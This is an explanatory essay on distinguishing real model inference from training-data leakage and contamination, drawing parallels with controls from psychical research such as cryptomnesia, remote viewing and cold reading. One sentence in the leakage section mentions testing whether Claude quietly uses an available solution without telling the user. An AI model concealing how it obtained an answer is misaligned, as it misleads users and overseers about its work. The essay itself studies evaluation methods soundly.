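# Telling real model inference apart from hidden leakage of training data

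## What it means to say a model could not have known

People sometimes credit a language model with an answer it could not have seen, such as the solution to a new problem, the author of an unpublished essay, or the winner of an election held after its training ended. They claim that the model inferred the answer, meaning that it worked it out from other information. The rival explanation is leakage, which covers every ordinary route by which the answer itself can reach the model. Psychical researchers faced the same choice when mediums and telepaths stated facts that nobody had told them, and many of their controls have counterparts in machine learning.

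In a hypothetical case, developers stop collecting text for a model at the end of January. In March, a school mathematics contest publishes a new problem, and the model gives the right answer, 412. The model may have solved the problem, but it could have given the same answer without solving it. Some text from March may have got into the training data after all, or the contest's author may have reused an old problem, word for word or with the names changed. The person asking may have revealed the answer in the question, or the model may have looked it up on the web. The tester may have picked the problem in a way that made the answer easy to predict. Or the model may have guessed, and the tester may not have reported its forty wrong answers to other problems.

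### Training and the cutoff

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. It writes by picking one, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called weights, which training sets.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes that process in stages. Developers gather text from across the internet and clean it. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model with smaller, more specialised datasets, such as example answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions. Text can therefore enter the training data at several points, and outsiders can rarely inspect it.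 Anthropic (2026) describes the training data for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models, possibly with some user data.

Engineers also use the word "inference" for running a model once its training is over. That sense is not meant here.

The training cutoff is the date after which no text is supposed to be in a model's training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists January 2026 as the cutoff for both the training data and "reliable knowledge", and the model was released that June. Such dates are less exact than they look. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates where a model's knowledge of events ends, puts that point at September 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whereas OpenAI declares a cutoff of July 2024 and the model's own output when asked is September 2021.

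If a model's training data ends earlier than its published cutoff, a claim of inference is unharmed, but data from after the cutoff can undermine the claim. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, and never meant them as a guarantee for experiments. A cutoff may cover only pre-training, with data on users' preferences added later. The release date is a firmer bound, because most developers don't change a version's weights after release. A cutoff also limits only the date of the training text, so a question that first appears after the cutoff can have an answer that has been in print for fifty years and may be in the training data.

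### Memorising and generalising

A model memorises a text when it retains what is particular to that text, and generalises when it learns a regularity that runs through many texts, which it can then use to produce answers that none of them contained. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and supplies the 31-digit answer. If the model later produces those digits, the output alone cannot show whether it repeated the text or did the multiplication.

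They separate the two by counting bits. They first measure how many bits it takes to store a given text with the help of a reference model that stands for the general pattern, then how many it takes when the model under study is also available. The number of bits saved is how much the model under study has memorised about that text.

When Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, the models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. If that figure carries over to larger models, one with 8 billion weights can store about 3.6 gigabytes. They mention a model of that size that was trained on around 7 terabytes of text, about two thousand times as much. A model therefore cannot keep most of what it sees in training word for word.

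A model tends to retain text that appeared often in its training data. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's recall of novels and found that, for books published before 1928, recall rose with the number of copies on the web (a rank correlation of 0.74 with Google's results). According to research reviewed in *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), models rely most heavily on memorisation for factual questions and show more generalisation in translation and reasoning. The review also describes evidence that models combine memories from partly overlapping passages, so the line between memorisation and generalisation is sometimes blurred.

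### How an answer can arrive

In the simplest kind of leakage, the training data contains the same text. Researchers call this contamination when the text is a test question or its answer. The human counterpart is cryptomnesia, in which a forgotten memory returns and the person mistakes it for new knowledge.

Developers filter exact copies of well-known tests out of training data, but paraphrases and close equivalents remain, and training on those is called soft contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) reports that solution fragments, discussion threads and synthetic data can also pass a filter and still point to the answer. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the training data of the open model Olmo 3 contains many items equivalent in meaning to test questions, despite its developers' strong efforts to remove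 duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on such equivalents raised accuracy on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, by up to 22 percentage points. Accuracy on a comparison test stayed flat, whereas a general gain in reasoning ought to have raised both.

A model also receives text when it is used. Companies put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's question, and these can be written after the model was trained. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app which stated that Donald Trump took office in January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024. The app would have correctly answered who became president in 2025 without forecasting. The question itself can also contain a cue, a detail that lets the model answer correctly without the claimed ability.

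A model can also find the answer through search engines and other tools without telling anyone. Anthropic tests for this by giving Claude programming tasks whose solution is already available on the computer, for example in a newer version of the software, and measuring how often Claude uses it without telling the user.

The choice of question can leak an answer even when no text does. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. A tester who keeps only questions with known outcomes can unintentionally give the same kind of hint.

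The remaining explanation is luck, which becomes persuasive when people report selectively, publishing successes and leaving out failures. An answer with a one-in-twenty chance of being right by accident will be right at least once in thirty independent tries about 79% of the time. In forecasting tests, a model that bases all its political predictions on one side winning an evenly matched election has a 50% chance of an excellent score. Paleka and colleagues note that this gives it a better chance of ranking first than honest probabilities would.

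### Three questions that people run together

Contamination raises three separate questions: whether the item leaked, whether the leak caused the model's success, and whether the model could have succeeded without it. People often answer one of these and then argue as though they had answered all three.

Researchers can detect a leak in several ways, from searching the training data to measuring how predictable the text of a test is to a model. Detecting a leak does not show that it caused the model's answer, because the model may have retained nothing of the leaked item. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of the field by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), notes that finding an item in the training data cannot by itself prove that it affected the answer.

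A leak can cause a success without being necessary for it. Suppose a student gets hold of an exam paper the night before and writes down a remembered solution in the exam, but is good enough to have solved the problem unaided. The leak caused her answer, yet her mark would have been the same without it. That mark is all we need to judge how good she is at algebra, but it would still be wrong to claim that she discovered the solution in the exam hall. Similarly, a test score is a claim about a model's ability, while "the model found a new proof" is a claim about how it produced one particular answer.

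For scores, the quantity to look for is the exposure effect:

exposure effect = (score on items the model has seen) − (score the same model would have had on those items unseen)

If a model scores 80% on a leaked test and would have scored 68% without the leak, the exposure effect is 12 points. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines the same kind of difference for a single training example, as the average performance of models trained with the example minus that of models trained without it.

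Nobody can measure the second score directly, because the developers trained the model only once, with the item either in the data or not. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) therefore marks that term as counterfactual. To observe it, someone would have to retrain the model without the item or any paraphrase of it. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) ran a simpler version of this experiment for 50 phrases, removing only the exact phrase each time. This required retraining 50 models, each tiny by current standards. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the experiment is not feasible for those systems.

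Researchers therefore estimate the missing score, for instance with a twin test, a new test written to match the old one in content and difficulty. They can also deliberately expose a model to the answers. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values to fill in. A private list determined the right value, which could not be worked out from the task. Singh then trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. One was given the answers to half the tasks and the other the answers to the rest, so every task had both a seen score and an unseen score.

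Accuracy on unseen tasks was about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Exposure raised it by between 3.22 and 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language, and some of the gain survived when Singh reworded or restructured the tasks. These effects are small given that Singh repeated each training record 32 times. Even in the most affected case, the model got only 35.67% of the exposed tasks right, and about seven in ten of those right answers would have occurred without exposure, assuming that exposure never turned a correct guess into a wrong answer. The sizes of the effects depend on Singh's settings, which scaled the adapters down, so they are no guide to the effect of exposure in a commercial model. The results do show that a model can answer a task correctly after seeing it in training without the exposure being the reason.

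### What a correct detail is worth as evidence

Often an evaluator has only one striking answer and no score to compare. How strongly that answer supports recall depends on a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the answer if the model is recalling the text divided by its chance if the model never saw the text. Multiplying the odds of recall before seeing the answer by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

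Chang and colleagues took passages of 40 to 60 tokens from novels, each with one character's name and no other names, masked the name and asked models to fill it in. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and got 0% right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, gets 0.6%. GPT-4 got 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. If 98% is the chance of a correct answer with recall and 0.6% is the chance without exposure, the ratio is about 163.

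The table compares that name with two other kinds of hit, using the same 98% for all three. It assumes that a model can do a certain sum unaided 95% of the time, and it starts from a sceptic's odds of 1 to 100 that the text was in the training data and the model is recalling it.

| The hit is on | Chance with recall | Chance without exposure | Ratio | Probability of recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
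| a masked name | 98% | 0.6% | 163 | 62% |
| one of four options | 98% | 25% | 3.9 | 4% |
| a sum the model can do | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 1% |

If the model correctly guessed a second masked name from the same book, and the two hits were independent, the odds of recall would rise to about 267 to 1. Even after a hundred correct sums, recall would still be less likely than not.

Whether a model could have known an answer depends on how likely it was to get it right without having seen the text, and people can easily underestimate that chance. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) lists hard-to-predict words that GPT-3.5 restored, including "Emma" in a passage from Jane Austen's *Emma*. But the passage also mentions Harriet and Miss Woodhouse, so anyone who knows the plot could fill the gap without remembering the sentence.

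Stock phrases similarly inflate the evidence. Tiwari and colleagues use the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", a placeholder name that is likely almost anywhere. They compare how probable an ending is after its own opening with how probable it is after openings drawn at random from the training data. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods had counted as memorised failed this check. The check does not help when the model can derive the answer. The digits of 2 to the power of 100 are very likely after a question that asks for them and unlikely after almost any other text, so they would pass as memorised even if the model had worked them out.

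A miss is much weaker evidence about a model's training data than a hit. BERT, an older Google model, scored close to zero on nearly every novel that Chang and colleagues tried, but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. They found the novel in the collection of books Google had used to train BERT. So a model can fail on 87% of the passages from a book in its training data, and one wrong name is next to no evidence that it never saw the text.

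Many real cases fall between the masked name and the sum. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and gave no date when asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues added a line to the system prompt that moved the stated cutoff to November, the model answered 15 November, which is correct. This looks like leaked text, but they don't call it proof, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the 15th may have been the most likely guess. If a model without the leak would name the right day at least one time in five, the leak can make the right answer at most five times as likely.

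## Psychical research: forgotten books and clues in transcripts

People, like models, can produce a correct detail without being able to say where they got it. Psychical researchers, who study claims of telepathy, clairvoyance and messages from the dead, met this problem early, because many of their subjects were honest and denied having any ordinary source. Sometimes the source was a forgotten memory, as with a woman who seemed to be in touch with a fourteenth-century courtier. Answers could also leak during scoring, as in the remote-viewing experiments that Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff ran at the Stanford Research Institute in California in the 1970s.

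### Blanche Poynings and *Countess Maud*

In 1911 the Society for Psychical Research published a report by the Cambridge scholar G. Lowes Dickinson about a young woman who, under hypnosis, had passed on what seemed to be messages from Blanche Poynings, a lady at the court of Richard II (reigned 1377–1399). The woman gave accurate details about the court, including at least 23 proper names, most of them of little-known people. The details came from *Countess Maud*, a historical novel by Emily Holt that she had read as a child.

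Stevenson (2017), in *Cryptomnesia and Parapsychology*, a lecture first printed in 1983, compared the case with others like it and credited Dickinson with a method that later investigators copied. The hypnotist lets the subject speak as the person from the past. In a later session he hypnotises her again but keeps her in her own life, and asks her to search her memory for the source of the material. Any book she names is only a lead, which the investigator has to check against what she said. In Dickinson's case the woman admitted she had seen the novel, and Stevenson thought this removed all doubt that the correct facts came from it. If she was about 25 at the time, as he supposed, the facts had lain dormant for more than twelve years. She had almost certainly read the book only once.

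Her case was one of cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a forgotten memory for new knowledge. Some psychologists prefer the term "source amnesia", which is more exact because the person remembers the content and forgets only where it came from.

A Finnish case has a fuller record of the search. *Many Happy Returns* (Harris, 1990) describes a schoolgirl who produced eight past lives when the psychiatrist Reima Kampman hypnotised her. As Dorothy, an innkeeper's daughter in medieval England, she sang a song that none of her listeners knew, in an old form of English. She had no memory of hearing it before. Seven years later Kampman hypnotised her again and asked her to go back to a time when she might have seen or heard the song. She remembered taking a book from a library shelf at thirteen and flicking through it. She named the book, a Finnish translation of a history of music by Benjamin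 Britten and Imogen Holst, and said where in it the song was. The song was "Sumer is icumen in", one of the best-known songs in Middle English. Stevenson obtained a copy of the page and found eighteen words of the song on it, in English.

That last check is necessary because hypnotised people tend to supply whatever the hypnotist asks for. In the 1950s the psychologist Edwin Zolik also asked subjects under hypnosis where their past lives had come from, and they named sources. Harris accepts these as the real origins. Stevenson was more sceptical because, in Zolik's reports, the match between the past lives and the supposed sources was far from close, and Zolik had not checked the sources independently. His subjects may have invented the explanation as well as the past lives.

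### Why her sincerity was no evidence

The woman in the Blanche Poynings case need not have lied. When people say they have never read about something, they mean that they don't remember reading about it. Someone who saw the book and forgot it will deny having seen it with as much conviction as someone who never saw it, so the likelihood ratio of an honest denial is close to 1. Her sincerity was evidence against deliberate fraud, but not against cryptomnesia, which doesn't involve fraud.

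Written records sometimes show how wrong an honest memory can be. In 1949 the poet Vita Sackville-West published a poem almost identical to one by Clifford Dyment. Of the 100 words in his first version, printed in 1943, 88 were in hers in almost the same order. She could not remember having seen his poem, but Dyment had a letter from her, dated 8 November 1944, in which she told him how much she had enjoyed it. She had received the book containing it for review. Without the letter, her denial would have been the only testimony about whether she had seen the poem.

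The exposure can also be too slight for anyone to think of it as reading. Stevenson investigated two women who received messages through a ouija board, a board of letters with a pointer that the sitters move, often without meaning to. On 28 September 1966 the board spelled out the name of Norman Denis, a Jesuit of Salisbury, Rhodesia, and a fellow of the Linnean Society. Four days earlier the *Daily Telegraph* had printed a death notice with the same facts. One of the women did not read the paper regularly but sometimes finished her husband's crossword, which was on the same page as the death notices. Stevenson concluded that she had taken in the notices without really reading them. This is plausible but not certain, because in that issue the crossword was in the lower right corner and the notice in the upper left quarter, so she would have needed to glance at the rest of the page.

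A language model's statement that it has never seen a text is even weaker evidence, because the model has no list of its training texts to check and can be wrong about its own training cutoff.

### How to trace a source

To verify a surprising statement, an investigator needs a document or a person that confirms it. But if the confirmation is a document, the subject might have read it. Every verified statement therefore has a possible ordinary source, and pointing to that source doesn't show that the subject used it.

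Stevenson proposed three rules for positively identifying a case as cryptomnesia. The subject's statements must match the source in detail. There must be evidence that the subject definitely or probably came across the source, not just that it was in print somewhere. And the explanation must cover the whole case, not only the parts that fit it. An investigator who cannot satisfy these rules may still suspend judgement.

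Stevenson believed that some mediums really had obtained knowledge by paranormal means, and his rules make such cases harder to dismiss. A sceptic can fairly object that the rules treat forgotten reading (cryptomnesia) and spirit communication too equally. Only forgotten reading is a known process, so it may still be by far the most likely explanation even when it hasn't been proved. The rules are still useful for finding out which source a person used, if any.

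A source's inventions are much better evidence that someone drew on it than its correct facts, which usually appear in many other places. In the 1970s a Welsh woman known as Jane Evans described six past lives under hypnosis, and a BBC documentary presented them as evidence of reincarnation. In one she was Livonia, who lived in Roman Britain in the household of the governor, Constantius. An authority on Roman Britain commented that anyone preparing such a story would have to consult numerous published works. According to Harris, Louis de Wohl had already done that research for his novel *The Living Wood*, published in 1947. Evans told the novel's episodes in the same order and spoke of characters de Wohl had made up, whom she could not have met in a past life, as if they were real people.

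An omission can reveal a source just as well. In another life Evans was a servant of Jacques Coeur, a rich merchant in fifteenth-century France. She knew about his house and his clothes but not that he had a wife and five children, which every history of him mentions. The documentary's producer thought this ruled out books as her source. But Thomas Costain left the family out of *The Moneyman*, his 1947 novel about Coeur, explaining in the introduction that they got in the way of the story.

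Evans refused to cooperate with the investigation, so Harris had no direct evidence that she had read either book. Stevenson accepts that a close enough match can itself be evidence that the subject saw the source. He gives special weight to mistakes repeated from a source. One hypnotised woman relived a witchcraft trial at Chelmsford and placed it in 1556. The trial took place in 1566, but a nineteenth-century reprint of a pamphlet about it gave the wrong year, and some later writers copied the error.

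However, investigators have to be sure that an apparent mistake really is one. In 1874 the English medium Stainton Moses gave the name, age and place of death of Abraham Florentine, an American veteran of the War of 1812. Researchers later found obituaries in two New York newspapers, printed a few weeks before the séance. Both gave the same age as Moses, but Florentine's widow had given a different one, so Moses seemed to have copied an error from the newspapers. Many years later Stevenson consulted the death certificate and found that the widow had been wrong. Moses and the newspapers had agreed on a true fact, which is much weaker evidence of copying than a shared error. Stevenson judged cryptomnesia possible or even probable, but unproven, because everything Moses told his sitters was in the obituaries but there was no evidence that he had seen them.

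Discrepancies can also be evidence against a suspected source. In a case from 1940, a medium's message correctly gave several details of a fatal accident that a newspaper had reported incorrectly. The medium could not have taken those details from that report, but this does not rule out any other way of learning them.

### The remote-viewing experiments

Remote viewing is the supposed ability to describe a distant place without any ordinary information about it. Targ, a physicist, and Puthoff, an electrical engineer, tested it in several series of sessions. In each session, a team member travelled to a target site while the viewer stayed behind and described whatever impressions came to mind. The experimenters recorded the description and had it transcribed. After each series, a judge received the transcripts and a list of the sites, visited the sites, and decided which transcript fitted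 which site best. Targ and Puthoff reported far more correct matches than chance would produce.

Matching is a sensible way to score vague material. If a viewer mentions water and something tall, a believer can find both almost anywhere, which is also part of how cold reading works. A judge who doesn't know the right pairing has to decide which site the description fits best. The chance rate is also easy to calculate. With nine transcripts and nine sites, random matching gives one correct pair on average, and the probability of five or more is about 1 in 270.

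The calculation assumes that the judge learns about the pairing only from the viewer's impressions. The psychologists David Marks and Richard Kammann failed to reproduce the result in 35 studies of their own, then examined the original procedure and published their findings in *Nature* in 1978. The transcripts contained clues to when sessions had taken place. One transcript mentioned the previous day's two targets, and some had the date at the top of the page. The judges also had a list of the sites in the order the team had visited them.

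Either detail would have been less harmful alone. A judge who has an ordered list of the sites can use dates in the transcripts to match each transcript to its site, even though a date doesn't describe the place. A transcript that mentions yesterday's two targets cannot belong to either of the first two sites on the list. References to sites already visited would help even without the list, because the judge could rule those sites out.

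A few such clues can produce an impressive score. Suppose they let a judge place four of nine transcripts with certainty, and the judge guesses the other five. The judge will get five right on average, one of them by luck. Anyone who assumed the judge had no clues would then report odds of about 270 to 1 against doing that well by chance.

Psychical researchers call this sensory leakage, in which information reaches someone in the experiment through the ordinary senses. Here it reached the judge, so the experiment would succeed even if an honest viewer described only imaginary scenery.

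Targ and Puthoff had published only a few transcripts and refused to hand over the rest, so Marks and Kammann got copies from one of the original judges. Marks then matched every transcript to the correct site using only the clues, without visiting any of the sites. This proved that the clues were sufficient, but not that the original judges had relied on them, since they might have ignored the dates and used the descriptions. Marks reported that when he and Kammann removed the clues and repeated the judging, the results fell to chance.

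### The edited transcripts

In 1980 the psychologist Charles Tart, with Puthoff and Targ, replied in *Nature*. They had removed the clues from the transcripts of one series and given the edited transcripts to a judge, and the score was still above chance. If the editing was thorough, this was a good answer, because it would mean that the leak was real but the result did not depend on it. The case would then resemble that of the student who saw the exam paper in advance but could have solved the problem anyway.

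Targ and Puthoff again refused to release the transcripts, so critics could not check the editing until the transcripts became available in July 1985. Marks and Christopher Scott reported in *Nature* in 1986 that clues remained in them. They found it "beyond comprehension" that Tart had failed at such a basic task, and concluded that the experiments had not demonstrated remote viewing.

Their finding means that the second judging can't count as evidence, because the clues were still present and could explain its above-chance score as well as the first one. The finding doesn't prove that the viewers had no ability. Tests without the clues are more relevant to that question, and the magician and investigator James Randi wrote that several other researchers had run such tests with negative results.

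The dispute also shows a weakness of editing as a control. An editor can only delete the clues he notices, and whether a remark is a clue depends on what else the judge knows. A comment about the weather, for example, is a clue only to a judge who knows which day was wet. An editor who knows the right pairings can also unintentionally leave hints about them through what he keeps and cuts. Developers face a similar difficulty when filtering paraphrased test questions out of training data.

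Shuffling both the list of sites and the transcripts protects better against clues about order, because it works even on clues that nobody has noticed. But it doesn't help when a transcript names an earlier target. The safest course is to prevent such remarks, for instance by using a new viewer for each session, who has no earlier targets to mention.

### Sealed answers

Like the judges, the person in the room with the subject must not know the answer. In the 1930s J. B. Rhine tested telepathy at Duke University in North Carolina with packs of cards, each card marked with one of five symbols. In many of the experiments, only a small wooden screen separated the subject from the card, and a subject could sometimes see its reflection in the experimenter's glasses. The symbols on some cards also showed through as slight marks on the back. Even when the card was out of sight, an experimenter who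 knew the symbol could give it away by a change of expression or breathing.

Locking the subject in a room does not always prevent cheating, because the subject may still be able to send information out. In one Duke experiment, a subject in a locked room used a switch to turn on a signal light elsewhere when ready to guess the next card. The subject scored 93 hits in ten runs through the pack, compared with the 50 expected by chance. Critics noticed that the subject could vary how long the light stayed on, and so could have used it to ask an accomplice for a particular symbol. Some symbols also came up far too often, which suggested poor shuffling or someone arranging the cards.

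Separating the participants does not protect a test if its records are not secure. In another of Rhine's experiments, two women worked 250 miles apart. One thought of symbols and wrote them down, while the other wrote down her guesses. Both were supposed to send their records straight to Rhine, but one sent hers to the other, who could have altered her own list to match. The scores were very high. When they repeated the experiment and both lists went to Rhine, the scores dropped to average. A sealed target guards against this kind of tampering. Someone fixes the answer before the test and gives it to a third party, who releases it only after the guesses are in and can no longer be changed.

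In the strictest version, the answer is not written down anywhere and no living person knows it. Stevenson proposed a test of life after death in which a person sets a combination lock and dies without telling anyone the combination. If a medium later supplies a number that opens the lock, it can't have come from an obituary or novel, and nobody needs a written copy to check it. The psychologist Robert Thouless devised a similar test with an enciphered message whose key he kept to himself. In his lecture, Stevenson could describe success with either test only as a future possibility.

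## Psychical research: cold reading, chance and selective reporting

A statement can look like knowledge even when nothing has leaked. It may be true of almost everyone, or so vague that the listener can fit it to the facts afterwards. It may also be one lucky guess among many failures that nobody published. Sealing the answer doesn't prevent this, because the person making the statement never needed it. Psychical researchers and their critics therefore looked for ways to measure how often a statement seems right by accident, and to stop experimenters from choosing which results to count.

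### Forer's personality sketch

The psychologist Bertram Forer once met a nightclub graphologist who claimed to read character from handwriting and cited his clients' agreement as proof. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes how Forer did much the same with his own students. He gave 39 of them a questionnaire about such things as hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later he gave each a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. The sketches were identical, made up of 13 statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

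The students rated how well the sketch described them, from 0 to 5. The average was 4.26, and 16 students gave it a 5. But when they marked each statement separately, only two students accepted all 13, so at least 14 of those who gave a 5 rejected or doubted at least one statement. The students rated the questionnaire even higher, and 38 of the 39 gave it a 4 or 5 as a measure of personality. The least impressed student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

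Of the 39 students, 38 accepted the statement about self-criticism. A mind reader could at best have got all 39 to accept it, so a student's agreement multiplies the odds of mind reading by at most 1.03.

Three weeks later Forer pretended to have lost track of who had given which rating, and asked the students to write theirs down from memory. Of the 32 present, 16 had given the sketch a 5, but only eight remembered doing so. By then he had told them about the trick, and they were embarrassed. People who want to believe in a reading presumably remember their ratings as higher than they were, which is a good reason to collect ratings at once and in writing.

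### How a cold reader works

Cold reading is more ambitious than a stock sketch, which takes no skill. Hyman (1977) defines it in *Cold Reading* as a way of persuading strangers that the reader knows all about their personality and problems. According to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*, one account traces the name to the slang of mediums in the 1920s, whose customers walked in "cold", meaning that the mediums did not already know them.

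A cold reader begins with general remarks about love, money and health, and watches the client's face and posture to see which remark matters. A palm reader can ask the client to choose between the heart line, the fate line and the health line, and the choice reveals the topic. Clients often relax at this point and describe the problem themselves. After a while, the reader repeats it back to them.

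Ray Hyman, a psychologist who had read palms for money in his teens, thought the most important trick in cold reading was to make the client interpret the messages. The reader explains that they can be unclear and asks the client to relate them to his own life. The reader can then blame the client if the reading fails. After a successful reading, the client will remember the specific events he thought of and believe the reader mentioned them.

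Some cold readings contain real inference. Hyman repeats a story from the 1930s about a woman who visited a character reader wearing expensive jewellery, a wedding ring, a cheap black dress and the kind of shoes advertised for people with foot trouble. The reader reasoned that her husband had recently died and left her poor, and that she now had a job that kept her on her feet. He correctly guessed that another man had proposed to her and that she felt guilty about marrying so soon. He worked all this out from her clothes and from what usually brought women to him. A chatbot can pick up similar hints from the way its user writes.

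Hyman was at first sceptical of palmistry, but his clients were so satisfied that he came to believe in it. Then a professional mentalist suggested that he tell some clients the opposite of what their palm lines indicated. Those clients were just as satisfied. If his success had depended on the lines, reversing their meaning should have ruined it.

### Rating a reading without knowing whose it is

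Forer used the term "personal validation" for testing a reading by whether the client agrees with it. He considered this test worthless for statements that fit everyone, and wanted predictions that tell one client from another. The remedy is blind rating. A reader produces readings for, say, ten sitters, and someone removes the names. Each sitter then rates all ten without knowing which one is theirs. If the reader has described anything specific to each person, sitters will on average rate their own reading above the others. Forer's sketch would get the same 4.26 whether or not it was the sitter's own reading.

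The psychologist Barry Beyerstein proposed a version of the test in which the sitters pick the reading that fits them best. In matching studies of this sort that Forer cites, projective tests such as inkblot interpretation worked fairly well when trained clinicians used them, but unstandardised handwriting analysis did not.

Blind rating controls for vagueness but not for leakage. The widow would still have recognised her own reading among ten, because the reader had seen her shoes. The reader must therefore never meet the sitter or hear the sitter's voice. The foils, which are other people's readings, should also come from sitters of the same sex and about the same age. Otherwise, a reader who knows only that a sitter is an elderly man will appear to know much more. A remark such as "you told me this was your second visit" also shows whose reading it is without describing the sitter, as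 the dates did in the remote-viewing transcripts.

### Book tests and sham book tests

Blind rating needs several people's readings to compare. With a single statement, the tester needs another way to find out how often it would fit by chance. The Society for Psychical Research tried to do this in the early 1920s for a speciality of the London medium Gladys Osborne Leonard.

In a book test, the medium gave the position of a book on a shelf in someone's home, a page number, and a hint about what was on the page. This was meant to rule out telepathy with the sitter, who usually didn't know which book stood there. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Book Tests* describes one in which Leonard told a sitter to look three-quarters of the way down page 149 of the sixth book on his lowest shelf for a word suggesting "falling back" or "stumbling". He found "stumbling-block". Eleanor Sidgwick, a leading member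 of the Society, reviewed 532 such hints in 1921 and judged just over a third completely or approximately successful.

Books contain many words, so a third may be less impressive than it sounds. The Society therefore asked 60 people to choose ten books each at random and only then open an envelope with three invented hints. The hints were a passage particularly relevant to their father, an allusion to circles, and frost or snow, each to be looked for in a set part of a set page. This gave 1,800 passages to check.

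| Invented hint | Complete successes | Complete or partial successes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to your father | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Circles of some kind | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| Frost and snow | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 1.9% | 4.7% |

Leonard's 36% is far above the 4.7% baseline, and Sidgwick thought her own marking had been the stricter of the two. But the table also shows how much the rate depends on the hint. Many objects are round, so partial successes with circles were easy to find, whereas a page either mentions wintry weather or doesn't. Leonard's hints varied far more than these three, so her success rate can't be compared directly with this baseline.

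In 1931 Theodore Besterman checked three of Leonard's successful booktests against 80 books chosen at random from his own flat, as he reports in *Further Inquiries into the Element of Chance in Booktests*. The first test had seven hints, including a "past condition", a reference to fire, a reference to light and an important word beginning with S. All seven had fitted the original book. About 28% of the hints fitted the random books, and one of those books matched six of the seven. Besterman warned that most of these chance hits were worth very little because the hints were so easy to satisfy. The same is true of many hits in a count such as Leonard's 36%.

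The third test was much more specific. Leonard had said there was a "long pole" just above the middle of a certain page, and the word "pole" was there. Besterman guessed that chance would produce this once in 300 tries, and the experts he consulted thought it even rarer. He found two hits in 89 tries, or one in 44.5, though he marked generously and neither passage contained the word "pole". Two hits are too few to fix the rate, since a true rate of one in 300 would still produce two or more about 4% of the time. Even so, the result is a reason to distrust anyone's sense of how unlikely a coincidence is.

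Besterman concluded that chance alone did not explain the results of Leonard's tests. He may have been right, but the cause need not have been a spirit. The sitters who marked her tests knew which passage she was supposed to have described, and people try harder to find a match in a passage they know is the intended one than on a random page. A better sham test would mix her real hints with hints meant for other books and ask people to mark them all without knowing which hints belonged to which book.

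### The ganzfeld dispute

The ganzfeld experiment avoids most of this trouble by offering a fixed set of answers. The receiver relaxes for about half an hour with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes, a red light shining on them and static in the headphones, and describes aloud whatever comes to mind, while a sender elsewhere concentrates on a randomly selected picture or video clip. Afterwards the receiver sees this target together with three decoys and picks the one that best matches their impressions. A receiver without telepathy will be right 25% of the time, however vague the impressions were.

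The parapsychologist Charles Honorton and a colleague published the first full experiment in 1974. By 1982 there were 42 experiments, and Honorton argued that together they established telepathy or something like it. Hyman reviewed the same studies and reported in 1985 that each had at least one of twelve kinds of flaw. Six kinds were statistical, and the other six were procedural, such as poor randomisation, poor security, incomplete records and possible sensory leakage.

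Some of the leaks were simple. If the sender holds a photograph for half an hour and the experimenter then puts that same photograph among the four, the receiver may notice fingerprints or a bent corner. A second, untouched set of pictures prevents this, but Honorton himself found that only 36% of the studies had used one. Randomising the order of the pictures also matters, because people tend to prefer the first one they see. If the target comes first too often, receivers will score above 25% without telepathy.

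Hyman's statistical complaint was partly about selective reporting within a single study. An experimenter could count only first choices, count a target ranked first or second, or have the receiver rate all four pictures and analyse the ratings. Each method has a 5% chance of giving a "significant" result when there is no real effect. With four independent methods, the chance that at least one gives such a result is about 19%. Methods applied to the same sessions aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%.

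Honorton replied by applying one measure, the number of correct first choices, to the 28 studies that had reported it. Of these, 43% were significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. He also calculated that it would take 423 unpublished failures to cancel the result, but this assumes that the hidden studies averaged exactly chance results. Fewer would be needed if people hid studies because they came out badly. However, the psychologist Susan Blackmore searched for unreported studies and did not turn up a large number of failures. She found only 32 studies, and five of the 14 that were complete, analysable and adequately designed were significant.

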